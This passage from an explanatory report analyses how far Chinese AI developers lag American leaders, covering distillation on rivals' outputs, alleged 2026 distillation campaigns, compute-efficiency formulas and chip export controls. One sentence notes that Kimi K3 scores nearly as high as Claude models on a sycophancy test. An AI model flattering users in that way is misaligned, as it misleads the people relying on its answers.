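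Followers also need time to train a model, even when they know the method. R1-Zero and R1 together needed about 280 hours of reinforcement learning on 512 chips, which is less than 12 of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. But V3's pre-training took almost two months on 2,048 chips, and DeepSeek had planned much of V3's design before it knew about o1. A company with no suitable base model would have had to train one first. Epoch suggests that a new training run typically takes three months, even for a follower that understands the leader's method on the day of release. The leader keeps working during those months. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.

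## Training on a rival's outputs

A leading developer can keep its methods secret, but customers have to be able to read its model's outputs. A follower can collect those outputs and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. This is the most disputed explanation of how Chinese developers keep up. American officials call it the core of those companies' strategy, while some researchers think it contributed little to their best models.

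### Matching probabilities and copying answers

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised the technique in 2015. They wanted to transfer what a large network (the teacher) had learned into a smaller, cheaper one (the student). Instead of showing the student only the right answers, they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. For a language model, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is

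loss = −Σ teacher's probability × log(student's probability)

where the sum covers every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2. A student that gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent has a loss of 0.60. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The student then knows that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than Melbourne, which it could not learn from the right answer alone.

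Hinton's group also made the near misses count for more. A network produces a score for each answer before it produces a probability, and they divided these scores by a "temperature" T:

probability = e^(score/T) / Σ e^(score/T)

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 69, 21 and 10 per cent. The full loss mixes this softened comparison with the ordinary loss on the right answer:

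total loss = (1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × T² × softened loss

The weight w sets the balance, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal that softening produces.

A company has these probabilities if it owns the teacher or has downloaded an open-weight one. Customers of a closed model usually get only text, so followers collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to predict them token by token, as in pre-training. In the example, the student would see "Canberra" and have a loss of 0.51. Over many samples, "Sydney" would turn up about 8 times in 100, so with more data the student could eventually learn the same probabilities. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on written answers, though most people now use it that way.

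"Distillation" can mean training on the outputs of a rival's model or of a developer's own models, which causes some confusion. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on Hugging Face, Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one. The specialists were apparently Moonshot's own models, so a mention of distillation in an account of K3's training is not evidence of copying from Claude.

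### From copied style to copied reasoning

On 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out, researchers at Stanford University showed how cheaply a model could be trained on a rival's outputs. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and answers, and trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, for less than $600 in total. In a small blind comparison, people preferred the resulting model, Alpaca, about as often as the OpenAI model. Later that month, another group of academics trained a larger LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they estimated that their model, Vicuna, had more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

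These results overstated the models' abilities. In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested a range of imitation models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the answers from their best imitations to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitations hardly improved on their base models unless the training data covered the task being tested. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without gaining most of its ability. Starting from a stronger base model helped a lot, while adding more imitation data helped little.

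Reasoning models made the copied text much more useful. A worked solution contains hundreds of steps to imitate, while an ordinary answer may contain only a conclusion. In mathematics and programming, the developer can also discard every solution that ends in a wrong answer and train the student only on the rest. A teacher that solves a problem in 30 per cent of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 16 attempts. Interconnects notes that distillation in general can produce a student better than its teacher, and this filtering is one way that can happen.

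DeepSeek ran the best-documented experiment, using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained several smaller models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that the data totaled around 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
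|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored higher on AIME than OpenAI's o1-preview, which was then four months old. The smallest student kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but got only 33.8 per cent on GPQA, a science test with four-option questions on which guessing gives 25 per cent. This is probably because school mathematics depends on a limited set of procedures, while GPQA also requires many facts, which a small network has little room to store.

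DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, that model solved 47 per cent of AIME problems, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled student of the same size. For a small model, copying a strong teacher worked better than trial and error and took far less computing. One distillation pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. But distillation depended on a base model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,500 times as much computing.

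### The allegations of 2026

R1's weights are free to use, and DeepSeek lets others train on the model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of outputs from their models to build competing ones. The dispute is about permission, since distillation is an ordinary technique that every large developer uses.

Across two disclosures, in February and June 2026, Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, in breach of its terms. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the figures. These are a company's allegations against its competitors, and SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts.

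The last column below gives a rough estimate of how much text that could be. Epoch AI suggested that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, and the table applies the same average to the other companies.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at that length |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 220 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
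| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |

The four counts add up to 45.35 million, slightly more than the headline total, probably because Anthropic rounded its February total down to 16 million. Alibaba's count covers only 22 April to 5 June 2026, which works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in the middle of that period, so much of the data could only have helped later models. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release. If so, a follower can start learning from a new frontier model almost at once, although training and testing its own model still takes time.

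On 22 July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House also accused the company of distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had covertly distilled American models on a large scale, including Claude Fable 5, and called this "stealing proprietary US technology". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

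On 8 September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, beginning in late 2024 or earlier and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak reasoning, because the amount of text a company collects doesn't show how much the text improved its models. As thezvi notes, Moonshot would distil even if it helped only a little.

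The section on DeepSeek has problems with dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the alleged distillation period. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both. In that case, the list does little to explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in January 2025, because it doesn't include o1, and the listed models that were available in time, such as GPT-4o, were not reasoning models.

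The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the document's sharpest line. DeepSeek's own report acknowledged that the figure leaves out a great deal, but buying the data would have added relatively little. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens for K3's output, somewhat less than the leading closed models cost. At that price, 4 billion tokens cost $60,000 and 100 billion cost $1.5 million. The omission is large only if the cost of the data includes what American companies spent to develop the models that produced it.

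Chinese replies have mostly denied that copying explains the results. DeepSeek had already denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that K3 must have set a world record, because Fable 5 "went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15". Chinese officials presented K3 as home-grown innovation, but some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* (Li, 2026). In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026).

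### How much computing it saves

If distillation shortens the lag, it does so by letting a follower reach a given level of capability with less compute, and so sooner. Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute this saves, but calls its own evidence patchy. One approach was to estimate how much more pre-training an ordinary Qwen2.5 model would need to match one trained on R1's outputs. The estimate was several times more on GPQA and at least a hundred times more on MATH. These estimates differ too much to be a good guide to general ability.

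Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the full models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do clearly worse on some other tests, especially those that need a lot of factual recall.

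From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. The saving is larger for a follower that wants only one narrow skill. The amount of data is no obstacle. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, and with exchanges of the length assumed above, a company could collect as much text in a day as DeepSeek used to train its student models. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought the 100 billion tokens MiniMax may have collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

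Distillation has limits, however much of a rival's text a follower has. Distilled models tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use, which may partly explain why open-weight models are further behind on held-out tests. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. For that, a model usually has to practise in varied environments and learn from its own mistakes, so the follower still has to build those environments and pay for the reinforcement learning.

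A follower can mix the two methods, which makes distillation's share harder to define. Its model can learn by trial and error while a rival's model writes the practice problems or grades the attempts.

### What distillation contributed to Kimi K3

K3 is the most important case because it came so close to the frontier and because the agencies allege that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train it. The dates rule out the strongest version of this claim, that Moonshot pre-trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. By scaling01's count, Fable 5 first came out only 37 days before K3, which is too little time to pre-train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. (Xian's shorter count probably starts when Anthropic restored access after a suspension.) K3's training data also reportedly ends in early 2026.

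But 37 days is enough for a late stage of post-training. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 together took less than 12 days, and training on collected answers is usually quicker. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for months beforehand. Xian's joke is therefore a good argument against the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that Fable's answers improved K3.

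Informed outsiders disagree about how much training on a rival's outputs helped Moonshot build K3. Lambert wrote that if illicit distillation contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". Lambert thinks Moonshot built the model by scaling up data, algorithms and model design as the leading American companies do, and that Chinese developers can now do more than follow quickly. Lambert has visited Moonshot and plainly admires its team, but also knows the work from having built large models. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis credited a small, very talented team with strong research in reinforcement learning, model design and data, according to The Decoder.

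thezvi gives distillation a larger part, calling it "clearly part of the story", probably with Fable 5 as the main teacher, but nowhere near the whole story. K3 is almost three times the size of Kimi K2, which explains many of the gains. thezvi also reports a useful estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged the quality of K3's pre-training from how well it does mathematics without writing out its reasoning. By that measure, K3 was about eight months behind.

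Overall, K3 was about four months behind on the ECI and six by thezvi's median guess. If Greenblatt is right, Moonshot's post-training narrowed the gap by two to four months, so distillation during post-training contributed at most roughly that much. It probably contributed less, because Moonshot's own reinforcement learning must account for some of the gain. But distillation's total contribution could exceed two to four months if Moonshot added answers from older American models to its pre-training data.

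K3's abilities give only indirect evidence. The Decoder linked its weak cybersecurity scores to gaps in Claude's answers. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview on some cybersecurity tasks a few weeks later, even though the same kind of data should have been just as hard to get. K3 also scores nearly as high as Claude models on a test of sycophancy, and thezvi wonders whether it picked up the habit from them. Perhaps it did, but the 2023 experiments showed that style is the easiest thing to copy, so sharing this habit with Claude is weak evidence that K3 has similar abilities.

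An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and their account fits the evidence on K3 better.

### The gap if the leaders slowed down

SCSP warns that benchmarks alone cannot separate home-grown progress from the gains of distillation. The dates of the alleged distillation campaigns don't help much either. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Most of that fall had happened by May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came within a few points of GPT-4o, but the earliest campaigns in the agencies' advisory date from late 2024. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while several of the alleged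 campaigns were under way. This timing seems to count against the theory that distillation drives Chinese progress, but Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's answers before 2024, and without distillation the gap might have grown faster still.

A simple model shows why the curves can't settle it. Suppose a follower makes some progress by itself and also learns from the leader, faster when the leader is further ahead:

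follower's gain per year = own progress + k × (leader's score − follower's score)

Here k measures how quickly the follower learns from the leader by any route, including distillation. If the leader improves at a constant pace, the gap settles at

gap = (leader's pace − own progress) / k

The frontier has recently advanced 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, two very different followers can both stay exactly 6 points behind, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

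| | Mostly home-grown follower | Mostly copying follower |
|---|---|---|
| Own progress | 8 points a year | 2 points a year |
| k | 1 | 2 |
| Gap while the leader gains 14 points a year | 6 points | 6 points |
| If the leader slows to 7 points a year | Overtakes after about two years | Stays behind, with a gap of 2.5 points |
| If the leader stops | Overtakes after 7 months | Overtakes after 12 months |

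The two followers have identical score curves until the leader's rate of improvement changes. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and compare the results. Only the developer could do that, and a company accused of copying has little reason to publish what it finds.

The difference matters to people who want American companies to slow down so that safety research can keep up. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into home-grown ones, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips, bought training environments and espionage. They think distillation deserves particular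 attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively fixable.

But some of what they count as American-derived would remain if American progress slowed. Smuggled chips, for example, would still run at full speed. Distillation would help less, because a student model gains less as it approaches its teacher, and followers would get closer to a slower leader. Predictions of a slowdown's effects would probably be better if they separated what depends on American companies' progress from what depends only on access to their products or chips.

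*America First*, an essay published after K3's release, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on public American models, slowing those models might slow everyone, without a treaty. The American companies might even keep their lead, because they could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work as much. The essay admits that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model comes from American ones, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to do so.

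Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States could safely slow down, but for nearly the opposite reason. Parrack puts little trust in a lead of a few months, because rivals could erase much of it by distilling models or stealing weights and research secrets. Parrack sees a safer advantage in computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much for AI as China. Parrack would slow research while companies continued to deploy AI, so followers could still train on the outputs of existing models. In the simple model, a follower that relied on copying would close most of the gap and then slow to the leader's pace, while one with strong research of its own could overtake the leader.

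## Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Followers avoid some of that expense by rebuilding published methods and training on a rival's outputs. They also save by training later, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year. How fast it falls largely determines how long a tenfold disadvantage holds a follower back.

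### The delay as a formula

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If a developer trains a new model with half the compute of an older one but with methods four times as efficient, the new model has twice the effective compute and should be more capable.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. Its compute grows c-fold each year and methods become g times as efficient, so its effective compute grows by a factor of g × c. It reaches the leader's present level once that growth has made up the factor of ten:

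(g × c)^years = 10, so years = ln 10 / ln(g × c)

If g is 3 and c is 4, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the delay is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year, the follower stays 11 months behind indefinitely. Shared efficiency gains shorten the lag but don't eliminate it. For any other compute disadvantage, the size of the disadvantage replaces the ten in the calculation, so a hundredfold disadvantage only doubles the delay.

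### How quickly training gets cheaper

Estimates of g are usually around 3 or 4, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3, but from the cost of running open models, which is only indirect evidence about training. Ho and colleagues got somewhat higher estimates from their common benchmark scale.

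Epoch AI is much less certain in its own overview. Published estimates of progress in pre-training alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because developers seldom disclose their training compute. One Epoch paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make its estimate up to nine times too high. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training. Including post-training, the overview's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

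A follower's g may be higher still, because it is trying to reach a level that others have already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this rate by comparing training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index. The estimate is 16× or 60× a year, depending on how the author averages the results, and the author expects about 20× for the following year. A commenter on the essay thought the estimate was too high but agreed that 3× was too low. Followers have also scored relatively better on Artificial Analysis's index than on the ECI, which is another reason to doubt the 60× figure.

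### How much compute each side has

A value of 4 for c fits the leaders fairly well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an older study, found that training compute grew four to five times a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures companies' total computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

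Spending has grown at a similar pace. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (Awesome Capital, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Only part of this spending goes to training models, since about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users.

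Followers' published training runs have grown far more slowly. The table uses Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates. Epoch marks its compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
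| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Training compute for the best open-weight model grew only about 1.5-fold in the year from then to Kimi K2.5. These figures leave out experiments, so followers' total compute use may have grown faster. Kimi K3 is much larger and presumably needed a good deal more training compute.

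### What a lag of four to eight months implies

The next table gives the delay in months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Follower's compute grows 4-fold a year | Follower's compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 18 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 |
| 60 | 5 | 6 |

If the follower's compute grows fourfold a year, an eight-month lag requires a g of about 8. That is close to Epoch's best guess, so the lag is easy to explain. A four-month lag would require a g of 250, which is hard to believe.

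Something else must therefore explain the shortest lags. If g is 10 and c is 4, a follower with a 3.4-fold compute disadvantage would lag by four months, so a follower with a tenfold disadvantage and the same lag must be making up a factor of about three in some other way. By Epoch's estimate, distillation could make up that factor. Tuning to benchmarks could also make the lag look shorter than it is. On held-out tests, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind, which a g of only 4 to 8 would explain without any other factor.

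Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Even if training methods became 60 times as efficient each year, they would have improved only about sevenfold in that time, which is too little to explain the elevenfold difference in compute. Epoch may have overestimated GPT-5's compute, the index may overstate K2.5's capabilities, or Moonshot may have used other companies' models to help develop it.

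### Why efficiency does not cancel a tenfold gap

In April 2026, Epoch's Anson Ho argued that companies with little compute probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage through efficiency. Ho's test is whether an efficiency gain helps them much more than it helps the leaders, because a method that helps both equally leaves the gap at tenfold.

Inventing better methods doesn't obviously pass that test. Scarce compute pushes researchers to be economical, and a failed gamble wastes less in a small training run. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and leaders can run more of those experiments. Ho notes that modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Copying helps both sides. Even distillation, which most clearly favours followers, probably doesn't make up for a full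 tenfold gap in compute.

Some improvements also increase efficiency more in larger runs. In an experiment described in Epoch's overview, a modern version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues in large models, followers have a lower g than leaders and the formula underestimates their delay. That is very uncertain, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute Kimi K2.5 used. Epoch also thinks that better training data explains much of the recent progress, and followers can buy data or generate it with a rival's model.

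Ho treats compute as the main factor in who can compete at the frontier, but does not rule out a breakthrough that would let a poorer company leap ahead.

### Followers with plenty of chips

xAI and Meta are American followers with plenty of compute. Epoch's central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI (now SpaceXAI). The figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain, because Epoch doesn't know how their parent companies divide up their chips.

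xAI's Grok 4 has the largest training compute in the table, more than seven times Epoch's guess for GPT-5. It matched OpenAI's o3, which was then almost three months old, and GPT-5 passed it 29 days later. Epoch considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. xAI could evidently reach the frontier by spending heavily on one model, but it could not stay there. SpaceX now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Trivium China (2026) reported that Anthropic had leased Colossus 1, xAI's campus in Memphis.

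Meta was closer to the frontier in the spring of 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI in April, two months after the first leading models at that level, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out. OpenAI had about 1.75 times as much compute as Meta, and the formula gives a delay of two to three months for that ratio. This matches the actual delay but proves little, because Anthropic reached the same level in February with only slightly more compute than Meta. Meta's position must also reflect its staff, methods and change of strategy.

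### Chips made in China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2022. Chinese developers have since relied on domestic chips, permitted imports, smuggled hardware and machines rented abroad.

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that it would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In the full report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100.

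Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. The strongest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly, and China makes little of it. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects those to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese makers, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 per cent.

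Training on domestic chips is also difficult because their software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China examines whether this is plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, the software problem can be overcome, but chips would still be in short supply.

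Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI used at the end of 2023. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much, based on the comparison in Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026).

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

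The United States loosened its policy on China's chip imports before tightening it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule capped shipments of each product at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

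Far fewer chips than that seem to have arrived. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, and that Nvidia stopped shipping the chip to China despite having some licences. The shortage is therefore partly the choice of China's government, which wants companies to buy domestic chips.

Renting compute overseas has been the easiest way around the controls. An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented capacity would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. On these figures, Chinese firms would have a little over 3 million in total at the end of 2026, about twice what OpenAI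 alone had a year earlier.

On 16 November 2026 the American government moved to close this route with a new rule. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power, and they must identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The rule also tightened licensing for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

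If the rule works, it could matter more in the near term than anything Huawei does. Rented capacity was projected to grow during 2027 by about twice Huawei's entire output for 2026. Tencent's president said that reduced access could mean a future model takes longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. A Maybank analyst thought the most vulnerable companies were start-ups such as MiniMax and Moonshot, which has come closest to the frontier, because they would have to rent from their rivals.

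### Whether the gap will widen

In April, Ho tentatively guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hadn't either. The gap in training compute alone had grown somewhat. Ho thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was less sure about the longer run, when China may make better chips. Z.ai's chief, Tang Jie, was more pessimistic about the capability gap, saying "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

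The formula gives an idea of what the new controls might do. Suppose g is 10, both sides' compute has been growing fourfold a year, and the controls reduce the follower's growth to twofold. After a year, the leader's compute advantage has risen from ten to twenty times and the delay from seven months to 12. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, forecasts a shorter delay, with the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Either effect would take time to appear, since companies have already trained many of the models they will release next.

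Two things could limit how much a shortage of compute hurts the followers. China is planning a large expansion, and projects already operating account for only 7.5 per cent of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China. The leaders may also have to expand more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that the world's investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so much faster growth would require dramatic economic changes.

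### Whether a compute advantage has diminishing returns

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have argued that even a permanently growing compute advantage might stop mattering. Their earlier work compared frontier models with "meek" models, which developers train on a fixed budget while methods and hardware improve. It measured capability by loss, the error a model makes when predicting unfamiliar text. Loss above its minimum falls with effective compute:

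loss = A × (effective compute)^−α

The constants A and α describe how quickly the loss falls. The leader's loss drops sooner, but both losses approach the same minimum, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion depends on the measure. The follower eventually catches up on any score with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers. If the score has no ceiling, the follower normally catches up only if the score grows more slowly than log(log(compute)).

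An example shows why the double logarithm marks the boundary. Suppose two developers start with the same effective compute, and the leader's grows 100-fold a year while the follower's grows tenfold. After t years, the base-ten logarithms of their growth are 2t and t, so the difference is t, which keeps increasing. Taking logarithms again gives a difference of log(2t) − log(t), which is always log 2.

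The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute should stay a fixed number of points behind. If the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the gap should widen.

The gap between models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. In the invented example below, each task has many steps, and the model must get all of them right. The last column shows the longest task the model completes half the time.

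| | Error per step | Steps it gets right | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, early | 1% | 99% | 69 steps |
| Follower, early | 2% | 98% | 34 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.1% | 99.9% | 693 steps |
| Follower, later | 0.3% | 99.7% | 231 steps |

A programmer who wants to hand over a whole project will notice the later difference more than before, while one who checks every short piece of code will hardly notice it. Chess is like the second case, since a cheap phone can now beat a world champion and further improvement doesn't change the result.

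This means that chip controls only delay a rival where there is a "good enough" level of capability, but can sustain a lasting gap where longer or harder tasks are always worth more. Fogelson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two. They also assume that followers share in progress on methods and hardware, which secrecy could slow, and acknowledge that the leader may pull ahead for a long time before the gap closes. The record since 2023 can't settle the question, because the theory is about compute budgets that keep diverging, and Ho guesses that the overall gap has been fairly steady.

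A single gaming graphics card is close to the fixed-budget case, although people use it to run models that developers trained elsewhere. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming card, which costs less than $2,500, matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

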